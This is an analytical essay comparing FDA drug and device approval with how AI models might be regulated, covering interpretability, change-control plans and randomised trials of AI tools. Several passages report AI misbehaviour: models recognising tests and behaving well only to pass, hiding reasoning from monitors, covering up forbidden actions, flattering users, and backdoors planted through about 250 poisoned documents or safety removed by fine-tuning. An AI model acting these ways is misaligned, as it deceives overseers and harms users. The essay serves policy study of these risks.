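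The FDA set out its recommendations in February in a non-binding draft, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). A company must identify a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality clearly linked to the disease, and its therapy must act directly on the underlying biology, according to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026). The company must also confirm that the therapy reached its target or made the intended edit. It can use good records of how the disease progresses in untreated patients instead of a randomised comparison group, according to PharmTech's *Impacts of FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework for Ultra-Rare Disease Therapies* (2026).

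FDA still wants clinical results and manufacturing data. Its draft guidance on individualized therapies creates no new approval pathway, and the existing legal standards still apply, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*. In October FDA added a draft on gene-editing products, including those with several variants covered by one application to begin human trials, according to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*. Grouping the variants makes sense if the company changes only the part of the therapy that finds the mutation, because it then knows what it has changed and roughly what the change will do.

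The FDA treats trial evidence and an understanding of how a drug works as partial substitutes. It may accept weaker trial evidence when a drug's mechanism is clear, and demand stronger evidence when nobody understands the mechanism. Its move from two pivotal trials to one follows similar reasoning, since the change should put more emphasis on biological plausibility, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The developer of an opaque AI model that had never been through anything like a randomised trial would have neither strong trial evidence nor a good understanding of how the model works, and so could not cite either kind of drug approval as a precedent.

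### Intellectual debt

In 2019 Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, gave the name "intellectual debt" to the gap between knowing that something works and knowing why. Medicine has always relied on some treatments that nobody could explain, though researchers later explained some of them, including aspirin. Zittrain expects machine learning to create such gaps much faster. He argues that a single unexplained system may do little harm, but that such systems become dangerous as they accumulate and interact.

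Testing every combination of drugs is impractical, because a thousand drugs make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Pharmacologists understand enough to predict many of the dangerous combinations, though they learned some of this only after patients were harmed. The hay fever drug terfenadine was safe for most people because a liver enzyme converted nearly all of it into another substance before it reached the heart. Some common antibiotics and antifungal drugs block that enzyme. Patients who took one of them with terfenadine could develop a fatal heart rhythm, and terfenadine left the American market in the late 1990s. Companies now routinely check which enzymes break down a new drug and whether it disturbs the heartbeat.

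Zittrain's best example from software is a used biology book that was priced at $1.7 million on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program kept setting its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, and the rival's program kept setting its price at 1.2706 times the first seller's, so each round of repricing multiplied both prices by about 1.27.

This example only partly supports Zittrain's argument. Both rules were simple, and each seller presumably understood their own, so opacity didn't cause the problem. But once the biologist Michael Eisen noticed the pattern in the prices, he could explain the spiral with one multiplication. If two opaque models had been setting the prices, he might have had only the prices to work from.

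### What an AI developer could put in the file

An AI developer could assemble a file like a drug company's, but much of it would be less useful. A model's weights are the closest equivalent to a drug's chemical structure. The developer knows them exactly, but can't check them for danger the way a toxicologist checks a molecule for groups of atoms that damage DNA.

Purity has a closer equivalent in AI, because a developer could document its training data and prove that the model on sale is the one it tested. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) treats clear documentation of the underlying models, including their training data, as the minimum needed to evaluate a product built on them. Training data can also contain harmful impurities. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents in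 the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of several sizes.

The comparison with drugs mostly fails for clearance and dose. A drug leaves the body, but code written by a model may stay in use for years. Slightly rewording a request can turn a refusal into a full answer, so developers can't interpolate between two tested requests as researchers do between two doses. Developers try out ideas on small models, much as drug researchers use laboratory animals, but larger models sometimes have abilities that the small ones showed no sign of.

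AI developers have a list of dangers to test for, such as whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. But the list is less settled than a toxicologist's. Carpenter and Ezell write of "deep ambiguity" about harms from AI, meaning that people can't reliably assign probabilities to them. Developers also have no warning sign like bilirubin, which has a known numerical relation to the serious harm it precedes.

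In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that drug researchers have a causal theory that helps them design trials and interpret the results. If a patient's weight affects how strongly a drug acts, researchers know to include people of different weights, and they can predict from the results how others of similar weight will respond. Similarly, a car that survives a crash at 50 km/h should survive a slower one, because the forces are smaller. They say the theory need not be perfect, since drugs have side effects that nobody can explain. But they think science has no such theory for deep learning, the method behind all the leading AI models. They imagine a chatbot that refuses every dangerous request in a test only because all of those requests contain the word "help". It would give bomb-making instructions to a child who asked without using that word.

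A random sample of the requests people send to a model would allow a statistical estimate of how often it fails on such requests, even without a theory of how the model works. The claim that no set of test questions, however large, can show how a model will behave in future is therefore too strong. The lack of a theory matters when the requests change, or when a rare request leads to great harm.

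AI may just be at an earlier stage than drugs, and regulation could produce some of the understanding that is now missing. AI Now Institute cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On that view, an AI regulator could start by demanding records that companies now have little reason to keep. This seems right for training data and test results, but no agency can get a full explanation of a frontier model this way, because nobody knows how to produce one. The FDA can demand absorption data because pharmacologists know how to collect it.

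### Reading a model from the inside

Interpretability researchers have been trying to find out how AI models work. Anthropic's team spent years breaking models down into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together, with the long-term goal of understanding models fully. It now works mainly on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Anthropic, 3 December 2026). A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

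Lindsey's more urgent reason for the change is that developers catch a good deal of misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and this is getting harder. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Meanwhile, AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

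An optimist can reply that a model is much easier to study than a patient. Drug researchers need two groups of people because they can't give the same person both the drug and a placebo at the same time. An engineer can effectively do this with a model by copying it, changing one internal value in the copy and running both on the same request.

Researchers have already used this advantage to correct a misleading test. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%, Nanda and colleagues recount. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team therefore interfered with the internal activity that accompanied this recognition. To find such a pattern, researchers can record a model's activity on text that looks like a test and on text that doesn't, and subtract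 one average from the other. They then weaken the pattern while the model runs:

new activity = old activity − (strength × pattern)

After Lindsey's team altered the model, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. But the team already suspected what was wrong and knew what to look for. The altered model also differs from the one customers use, so 8% is only a rough guide to how Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it does not recognise a test.

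A newer tool could help when researchers don't know what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a model, one to describe the model's internal activity in words and the other to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but hadn't said so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthful or readable descriptions, so a description could help the second copy and still mislead a person. The researchers therefore confirmed their main findings by other methods.

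Some researchers now doubt that models are as tangled inside as most of the field had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main function and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron is a small unit that computes one number. In 2023, researchers on a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, even on their most generous measure. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one function. He also works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron does would not be enough to predict what billions of connections do together. Biologists know the functions of thousands of proteins, and most new drugs still fail in trials.

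Single neurons in AI models already have some practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. The models did worse on questions about hacking, but most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. A regulator who saw only the test scores would have thought those models safer than they were.

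Results like that make interpretability worth including in a developer's file as supporting evidence. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already monitors models in use with tools that turn their internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The FDA can rely on Hy's law because doctors have followed many patients whose blood showed the warning and know how often their livers failed. Nobody has a comparable record of how often AI models did serious harm after their internal monitors found nothing wrong.

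## What exactly would be approved

A drug company's application describes one product, and the FDA's decision applies only to that product. Carpenter and Ezell count an identifiable unit among the conditions that make approval regulation workable. For medicines, the unit is the molecule more than the company that sells it. An AI developer would find the unit much harder to define.

### One molecule, one stated use

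Every tablet in a trial contains the same molecule in a known amount, so researchers can add together the results from all the patients. Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug and 30 of them develop a liver problem. The rate is 1%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of patients)

which comes to about 0.36 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.4%.

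Now suppose the company changed the tablet halfway through, and that 5 of the cases were among the first 1,500 patients and 25 among the rest. The rate was 0.3% on the old tablet and 1.7% on the new one. The overall figure of 1% understates the risk to future patients, who will all get the new tablet.

Manufacturers sometimes change their tablets, and other companies copy them. To decide whether a generic copy is close enough to the original, the FDA compares how much of the drug reaches the blood and how high its concentration rises. For both measurements, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of copy to original must fall between 80% and 125%. A copy that passes can rely on the original's trials. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI models, so a developer that changes its model can't easily show that the old test results still apply.

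The indication, the use a drug is approved for, matters as much as the molecule because FDA weighs the drug's harm against its benefit for that use. FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, with strict controls to prevent pregnancy. The molecule was as dangerous as ever, but these patients had far more to gain than the people who had once taken it for sleep.

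Researchers also need an indication before they can design a pivotal trial, because nobody could test a molecule "for general use".

### Prescribing off-label

Once a drug is on the market, American doctors may prescribe it for conditions, doses or patients that its label does not mention. This practice, called off-label prescribing, is legal because the FDA regulates what companies sell and claim, and leaves the practice of medicine to doctors. In 2006 David Radley and colleagues estimated that 21% of prescriptions for common drugs in American doctors' offices were off-label, and that most of these had little or no scientific support. Some off-label prescribing is sensible. For example, sick children need treatment, and companies have often not tested their drugs on children.

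Defenders of general-purpose AI could cite off-label prescribing as a precedent for letting people use approved products in untested ways, but several groups restrain the practice. A doctor has to write the prescription, and can be sued or lose their licence if it was reckless. Insurers can refuse to pay, and Medicare's drug plans generally cover an off-label use only if recognised reference works support it. Drug companies mostly may not promote off-label uses, and in 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a case partly about such promotion.

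*What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, the AI Now Institute's summary of an expert discussion, describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence for cases where the FDA's own review was not rigorous enough. The institute considers the equivalents in AI immature. Carpenter and Ezell similarly note that much of the control over approved drugs comes from professional prescribers and the courts, and that such institutions are at an early stage for AI.

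Even with these restraints, off-label use can cause serious harm. In the 1990s American doctors prescribed two appetite suppressants, fenfluramine and phentermine, together. FDA had approved each for short-term use, but never the combination. Millions of people took the combination before doctors linked it to damaged heart valves in 1997, and fenfluramine left the market that year.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump in their breast usually gets an answer without going through a doctor or insurer. The chatbot also has no label like a drug's, so neither the user nor the developer can easily tell when a use goes beyond what anyone has tested.

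### What can change after testing

Suppose a regulator has tested a model and a hospital wants to offer it to nurses. The hospital might first fine-tune it, or train it a little further on the hospital's own examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and a small amount can have wide effects. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code.

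The hospital could also change the product a great deal without altering the weights. It would probably write system instructions, which the model receives before every conversation and the user normally doesn't see. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted praise of Hitler. The company blamed an update that had added instructions such as not being afraid to offend people, and said the fault lay outside the underlying model.

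If the hospital connects the model to its prescribing system, a mistake about morphine can become an actual order. The surrounding software, often called scaffolding, controls what information the model receives, how long it can work on a problem and whether a second model checks the result. Safety filters are usually separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers, and a developer may relax them for some customers. Many chatbots also have a memory, which adds notes from earlier conversations to the current one, so a tester with a new account isn't testing quite the same system as a nurse who has used it every day for a year.

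Developers also update models that are already in use, often under the same name. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, but OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later.

Three versions of a model, ten sets of instructions, filters that are on or off and eight tools that are each connected or not make 3 × 10 × 2 × 2⁸ = 15,360 possible products. Most of them probably behave much alike, but without a good theory of how the model works, a regulator can't be sure which differences are harmless. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the same problem affects reports of harm, because a regulator has to know which other systems a report applies to.

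### Two disputed scores

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of reasoning puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules of small interactive worlds. It used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so which model does better on these puzzles depends on the software around them.

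Both of Astra's scores are correct, and a regulator would need them for different purposes. A customer judging how useful a product is needs a score for the product as sold. But if the test had measured skill at breaking into computers, the higher score would matter more, because other people could build similar software after the model's release. A regulator that had tested only the standard setup would have underestimated what the model could do.

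The other case concerns chatbots' answers to questions about how to vote. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and for Anthropic's Claude the figure was one in three. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for software developers. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the ordinary website.

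If Anthropic is right, part of the test measured a product that few voters use, but if the nonprofit is right, the missing safeguards made little difference to the accuracy of these answers. An approval system would avoid much of this argument by requiring the developer to state beforehand which configuration it wanted approved, and testers to use that one. It would still have to deal with the developer interface, because other companies build products on it and their customers may also lack any safeguards that are inactive there.

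### Four things a regulator could approve

The simplest thing to approve would be the trained model, meaning the weights alone. They are a computer file, so a regulator could verify that two copies are identical, and one review could serve thousands of products. But that review would miss everything other people add afterwards, including the prescribing system in the hospital example.

A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other companies build products. For medical products, FDA has so far leaned against evaluating the foundation model by itself. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, about products built on models that generate text or images. In the paper, FDA proposed to evaluate "the final user-facing device" instead, according to quotations in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative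 AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

Companies that build on a foundation model often know little about how its developer trained it. FDA therefore asked whether developers might voluntarily give it a confidential "master file" covering matters such as training data, known failures and commitments about updates. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that device makers could refer to the file in their own applications, but that it would not clear the model for any medical use. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compared the idea to the files that makers of gel capsules give FDA so that the agency can assess drugs sold in those capsules. The filing process is similar, but a capsule contributes little to what a drug does, whereas the foundation model may produce nearly everything a medical chatbot tells a patient.

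A regulator could instead approve the model together with its safeguards, as the developer offers it to the public. This is closer to what people use, and testing it could reveal that a filter doesn't work. But the tests wouldn't show what happens when a customer fine-tunes the model or when someone steals the weights and runs them without the filters. The regulator would also have to decide how much a filter can change before the product counts as new.

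Approving each application separately would suit the FDA's methods best, because an application has a stated use, such as summarising discharge letters. But nobody would submit for approval the uses that people invent for themselves. Carpenter and Ezell add that the companies deploying a model may lack the expertise, money and access to information to test it as rigorously as its developer could.

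Finally, a regulator could license the developer, much as governments license banks, and trust it to test its own products. The FDA tried something like this for medical software between 2017 and 2022, in a pilot with nine companies that included Apple and Samsung. It concluded that such a scheme would need a change in the law. A licence would suit products that change every week, but a careful company can still release a bad model, and the licence would not cover other companies that modify it.

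### Approving changes in advance

FDA already has a method for AI medical devices that change after approval. Under a predetermined change control plan, a company gets permission for specific future changes when it gets permission to sell the device. FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA set out what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version in August 2025.

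Suppose a company sells software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs, and it expects clinics to start using a new type of camera. It would proceed roughly as follows.

1. The company describes the planned change, which is to retrain the software so that it also reads photographs from the new camera.
2. It writes a protocol for collecting the new data, retraining the software, testing it and releasing the update. It might promise to test the new version on 1,000 patients, and to release it only if it catches at least 87% of those with the disease and does no worse than the old version on the old camera.
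3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the change. Colours might look different in the new photographs, for instance, which could make the software miss early signs of disease.
4. FDA reviews the plan along with the rest of the application. If it authorises the device, the plan becomes part of the device's official description.
5. When the new camera arrives, the company retrains the software and runs the tests it promised. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application.

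The company has to carry out the changes exactly as the plan specifies, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in a legal alert. If it wants to make a different change, or the new version fails the tests, it needs a new submission. FDA also generally expects planned changes to keep a device within its intended use, so the company could not use this plan to start selling its software for detecting brain tumours.

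The method works because the company knows what the software is for, so it can say what would count as an improvement and set a pass mark. This is difficult even for generative products with a medical purpose. Their makers can change the underlying model, instructions, reference sources or filters, and Hall Render notes that many such changes are hard to specify fully in advance. More basically, Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that pass marks should come from a company's design requirements for its product, but that FDA's paper does not discuss how to write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary so much.

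The developer of the foundation model also makes some changes that the device maker can't control. FDA's possible responses to any change range from having the device maker document it in its own records to requiring FDA's authorisation first, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which describes options FDA is still considering. Another idea in the paper is to repeat the device's original tests after each change. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies win FDA clearance, has proposed running such tests every night in case a supplier has changed the model without notice.

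The FDA also suggests testing whether a product stays within its intended use when users try to trick it or gradually lead it off task. Refusing too many legitimate requests would count as a failure too. Such tests would help a company turn a general-purpose model into a product with a stated use by showing that the product does one job and reliably declines others.

None of this is policy yet. FDA says the paper proposes no rules and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to adopt these ideas. The paper has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. MedTech Dive reported in September that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI but that, according to a government spokesperson, none used generative AI.

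The developer of a general-purpose chatbot could still borrow part of the method. It could agree with a regulator on a fixed set of tests, such as whether the chatbot refuses to help with weapons, and promise not to release any update that fails them. This rule would be useful for known dangers, but it would not be much like FDA's approval of a change, because the developer of the eye software knows what its retraining is meant to do and what else it might affect. A chatbot's developer may train it to write better code and find that it has also become better at breaking into computers.

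### Use by use, or a list of forbidden outcomes

Some people conclude that general-purpose AI can only be approved one use at a time. The AI Now Institute argues that FDA's approach translates most directly to particular applications, where safety and effectiveness are easiest to check. For the underlying models, it sees "potentially intractable" problems, such as identifying every possible harm in advance. Approving each use separately is also how FDA approaches devices, and it fits the reliabilist condition of using opaque models only for validated tasks. Most AI devices have reached the American market because FDA found them substantially equivalent to an existing device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* lists intended use first among the things FDA compares, so a chatbot with no stated use cannot be matched to an existing device.

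The weakness of this view is that people don't wait for a use to be approved. In a study cited by MedTech Dive, nearly a quarter of people who used large language models said they had used one for their mental health. The FDA does not currently have authority over commercial chatbots. If a regulator reviewed only products with a stated therapeutic use, it would not check the general chatbots that many people already rely on. If it banned every unapproved use, it would have to stop people from asking chatbots ordinary questions.

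The alternative is to replace the indication with a list of outcomes that a system must not cause, whatever people use it for. A regulator might forbid the release of any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, or that can escape its developer's control. It would not need to know the user's purpose, because no purpose would justify these outcomes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already contains a similar list, though not as a condition for approval. It names four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

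Critics can object that this abandons the weighing of benefits against risks at the centre of drug approval. The FDA accepts dangerous drugs when the benefits are large enough, as it did with thalidomide. Much of the knowledge that would help someone make a weapon would also help someone develop a vaccine, and a regulator with only a list of harms would have to decide how much help from an AI system is too much without an agreed benefit to weigh against the risk. This objection is strong for moderate harms but weaker for an attack that could kill thousands of people, since hardly any benefit to a single user could justify a substantial chance of that.

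A list can also leave things out. Carpenter and Ezell warn of a tendency to assume that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. Even if a regulator doesn't require a stated use, it still needs a defined product, because a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack depends on its tools and scaffolding, and its filters determine whether it will help with a weapon. The regulator would have to test the strongest configuration people could plausibly assemble, as well as the one on sale.

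The two approaches can be combined. In a 2023 report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop suggest FDA-style oversight in which a central body examines foundation models and existing regulators approve applications in their own fields. This seems better than either approach alone, because the central body could look for dangers common to every use and FDA could judge whether a medical product helps patients. But suppose a man with chest pain asks an ordinary chatbot whether he needs an ambulance, it wrongly tells him to rest, and he dies. The developer never sold the chatbot as a medical device, and a single death would not be on a list of catastrophes, so it is quite possible that no regulator would have tested the answer he got.

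## Randomised trials and benchmarks as evidence about AI

A regulator could test a chatbot's advice on chest pain much as it tests a drug, by giving the chatbot to some people and not others and comparing what they decide to do. Researchers have run trials like this on chatbots and coding tools, and a somewhat different kind on diagnostic software. The results were often worse than the systems' laboratory scores suggested.

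### Finding eye disease in ten clinics

The trial behind FDA's first authorisation of an autonomous diagnostic system shows how closely a test of narrow AI can follow a drug's pivotal trial. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports on 900 people with diabetes, enrolled at ten primary care sites, who had no known history of retinopathy, the damage that diabetes can do to the retina. The company locked its software before the trial and discussed the pass marks with FDA. The software had to catch more than 85% of the patients with more than mild disease and clear more than 82.5% of the others.

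Clinic staff with four hours of training photographed each patient's eyes, and the software produced a diagnosis from the photographs. Certified photographers also took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, which experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded. The trial was not randomised, because every patient had both tests and the experts' grading was treated as the correct answer. Researchers need randomisation to estimate what would have happened to patients without a treatment, but they can check directly whether someone has an eye disease.

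Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had the disease, and the software detected it in 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, its detection rate was 87.2%, and it correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease, which was enough to pass. The margin of error for the detection rate ranged from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be a little below the pass mark.

An almost identical system had caught 97% of cases in a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the photographs taken by clinic staff, and partly to the experts' wider pictures, which showed disease outside the software's images. A regulator that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3 sick patients in 100 instead of 13.

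The trial measured accuracy, not whether patients kept their sight. Accuracy counts for a lot here because doctors already know that early treatment prevents blindness. But an accurate test helps only people who get screened, and many people with diabetes don't. A later randomised trial, ACCESS, studied that problem in young patients. With autonomous AI, all of them completed their screening, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*.

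Companies still run trials of this kind. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies of a rival system in more than 1,200 patients.

### Medical advice for the public

A chatbot's medical advice is harder to grade, because the result depends on what the user asks and does with the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a February 2026 study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, therefore tested people and chatbots together. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what the person should do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of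 action in each.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+, or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually an internet search or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best action about as often as the people using models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

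The transcripts show where the models' knowledge failed to help users. A relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only some of the important symptoms. Users then had trouble choosing among the suggestions, about two-thirds of which were wrong. The models could also be inconsistent. When two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

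The participants were role-playing, and people who are really ill know more about their symptoms and have more reason to mention them. The models are also old (GPT-4o came out in May 2024), and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Still, even an accurate exam score would not have revealed these failures. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, said that AI systems need testing with real users just as new medicines need clinical trials, according to mivision.

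The same kind of model can do better in a different product. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports on a tool that checks for mistakes while clinicians in Nairobi fill in patients' records, and alerts them only when it finds one. Across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The clinicians knew which symptoms to record, and the tool did not depend on them to ask the right question.

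### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, used a randomised trial to find out whether AI speeds up programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing. For each task, the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, which mostly meant Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers then estimated

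effect = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers had fixed the list of tasks before randomisation, so producing more code or splitting one job into several could not make AI look better. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed the saving had been 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. If METR had only asked the developers, it would have reported a time saving of about 20%.

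METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR believes the real gain was probably larger and calls its data very weak evidence, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some developers.

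Drug researchers have had trouble keeping control groups off the treatment being tested. In early AIDS trials, some patients shared their pills so that nobody would get only the placebo. But a patient usually can't buy an unapproved drug, so most people who want it have to join a trial and accept the chance of a placebo. AI companies put their products on sale first, and by the time anyone organises a trial, the people who gain most from the product may be unwilling to give it up. Requiring trials before release would make it easier to find a control group, since participants could not yet have come to rely on the new model. The control group could keep using older models, and the trial would then measure what the new one adds.

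Surveys are a poor replacement for randomised trials. Respondents to a May survey by METR (2026) typically said AI made them about three times as fast. METR's staff gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group it studied, possibly because they remembered how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

Speed is also only part of what an employer wants. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from 22,000 developers whose individual gains persisted while code review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster. The data came from ordinary workplace records with no randomised control group, so AI may not have caused all of the growth. But a trial that only timed each task would miss any bug that appeared later.

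### Whether AI helps novices do dangerous work

Trials can measure danger as well as benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work that someone could misuse. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks.

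Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main set of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. This is only partly reassuring, because with so few successes the margin of error runs from AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by about 40%, though it may have made no difference.

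*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a much bigger effect on problems solvable at a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models alone often did even better. A regulator that saw only this study would probably have concluded that mid-2020s models make novices dangerous, while one that saw only the laboratory trial would have been fairly unconcerned. The laboratory trial is closer to the harm in question, so it deserves more weight as evidence about the models it tested. It is weaker evidence about later models, which may give better practical help.

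### How few AI devices have had trials

The FDA does not usually require anything like these trials for medical AI. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reviews every AI device that the agency had authorised by 5 December 2025. It links only 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5%, to a registered prospective trial, meaning one that follows patients forward in time, though by its own breakdown four of the 34 trials were retrospective. Twelve had posted results. Only three trials had a main endpoint that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live normally. Another 28 measured accuracy or some other surrogate, as the eye disease trial did. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

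The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers looked for trials that the FDA's public summaries linked to, and companies don't publish everything. They also had no comparison group of ordinary devices, so they can't say whether AI devices are worse. But an earlier review, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found much the same. Only six of the 691 AI devices cleared by 2023 reported a randomised trial.

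The reason is mostly legal. Most AI devices need only be shown to be substantially equivalent to an older device, whereas a new drug needs controlled trials of its own. The older device may have been cleared the same way, so Abulibdeh and colleagues warn that a gap in the evidence can pass from one generation of products to the next.

Device makers can reasonably argue that it would be wasteful to follow thousands of patients to see who dies when a program only measures the size of the heart on a scan. A technician would otherwise do this by hand, and doctors already know what the measurement is good for. The argument is weaker for a program that finds disease doctors would have missed, because finding more disease does not always help. South Korean doctors began screening many healthy adults for thyroid cancer around 2000. By 2011 they were diagnosing it about 15 times as often as in 1993,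 but deaths from the disease had hardly changed. Most of the extra patients had their thyroids removed, and some suffered damage to their vocal cords.

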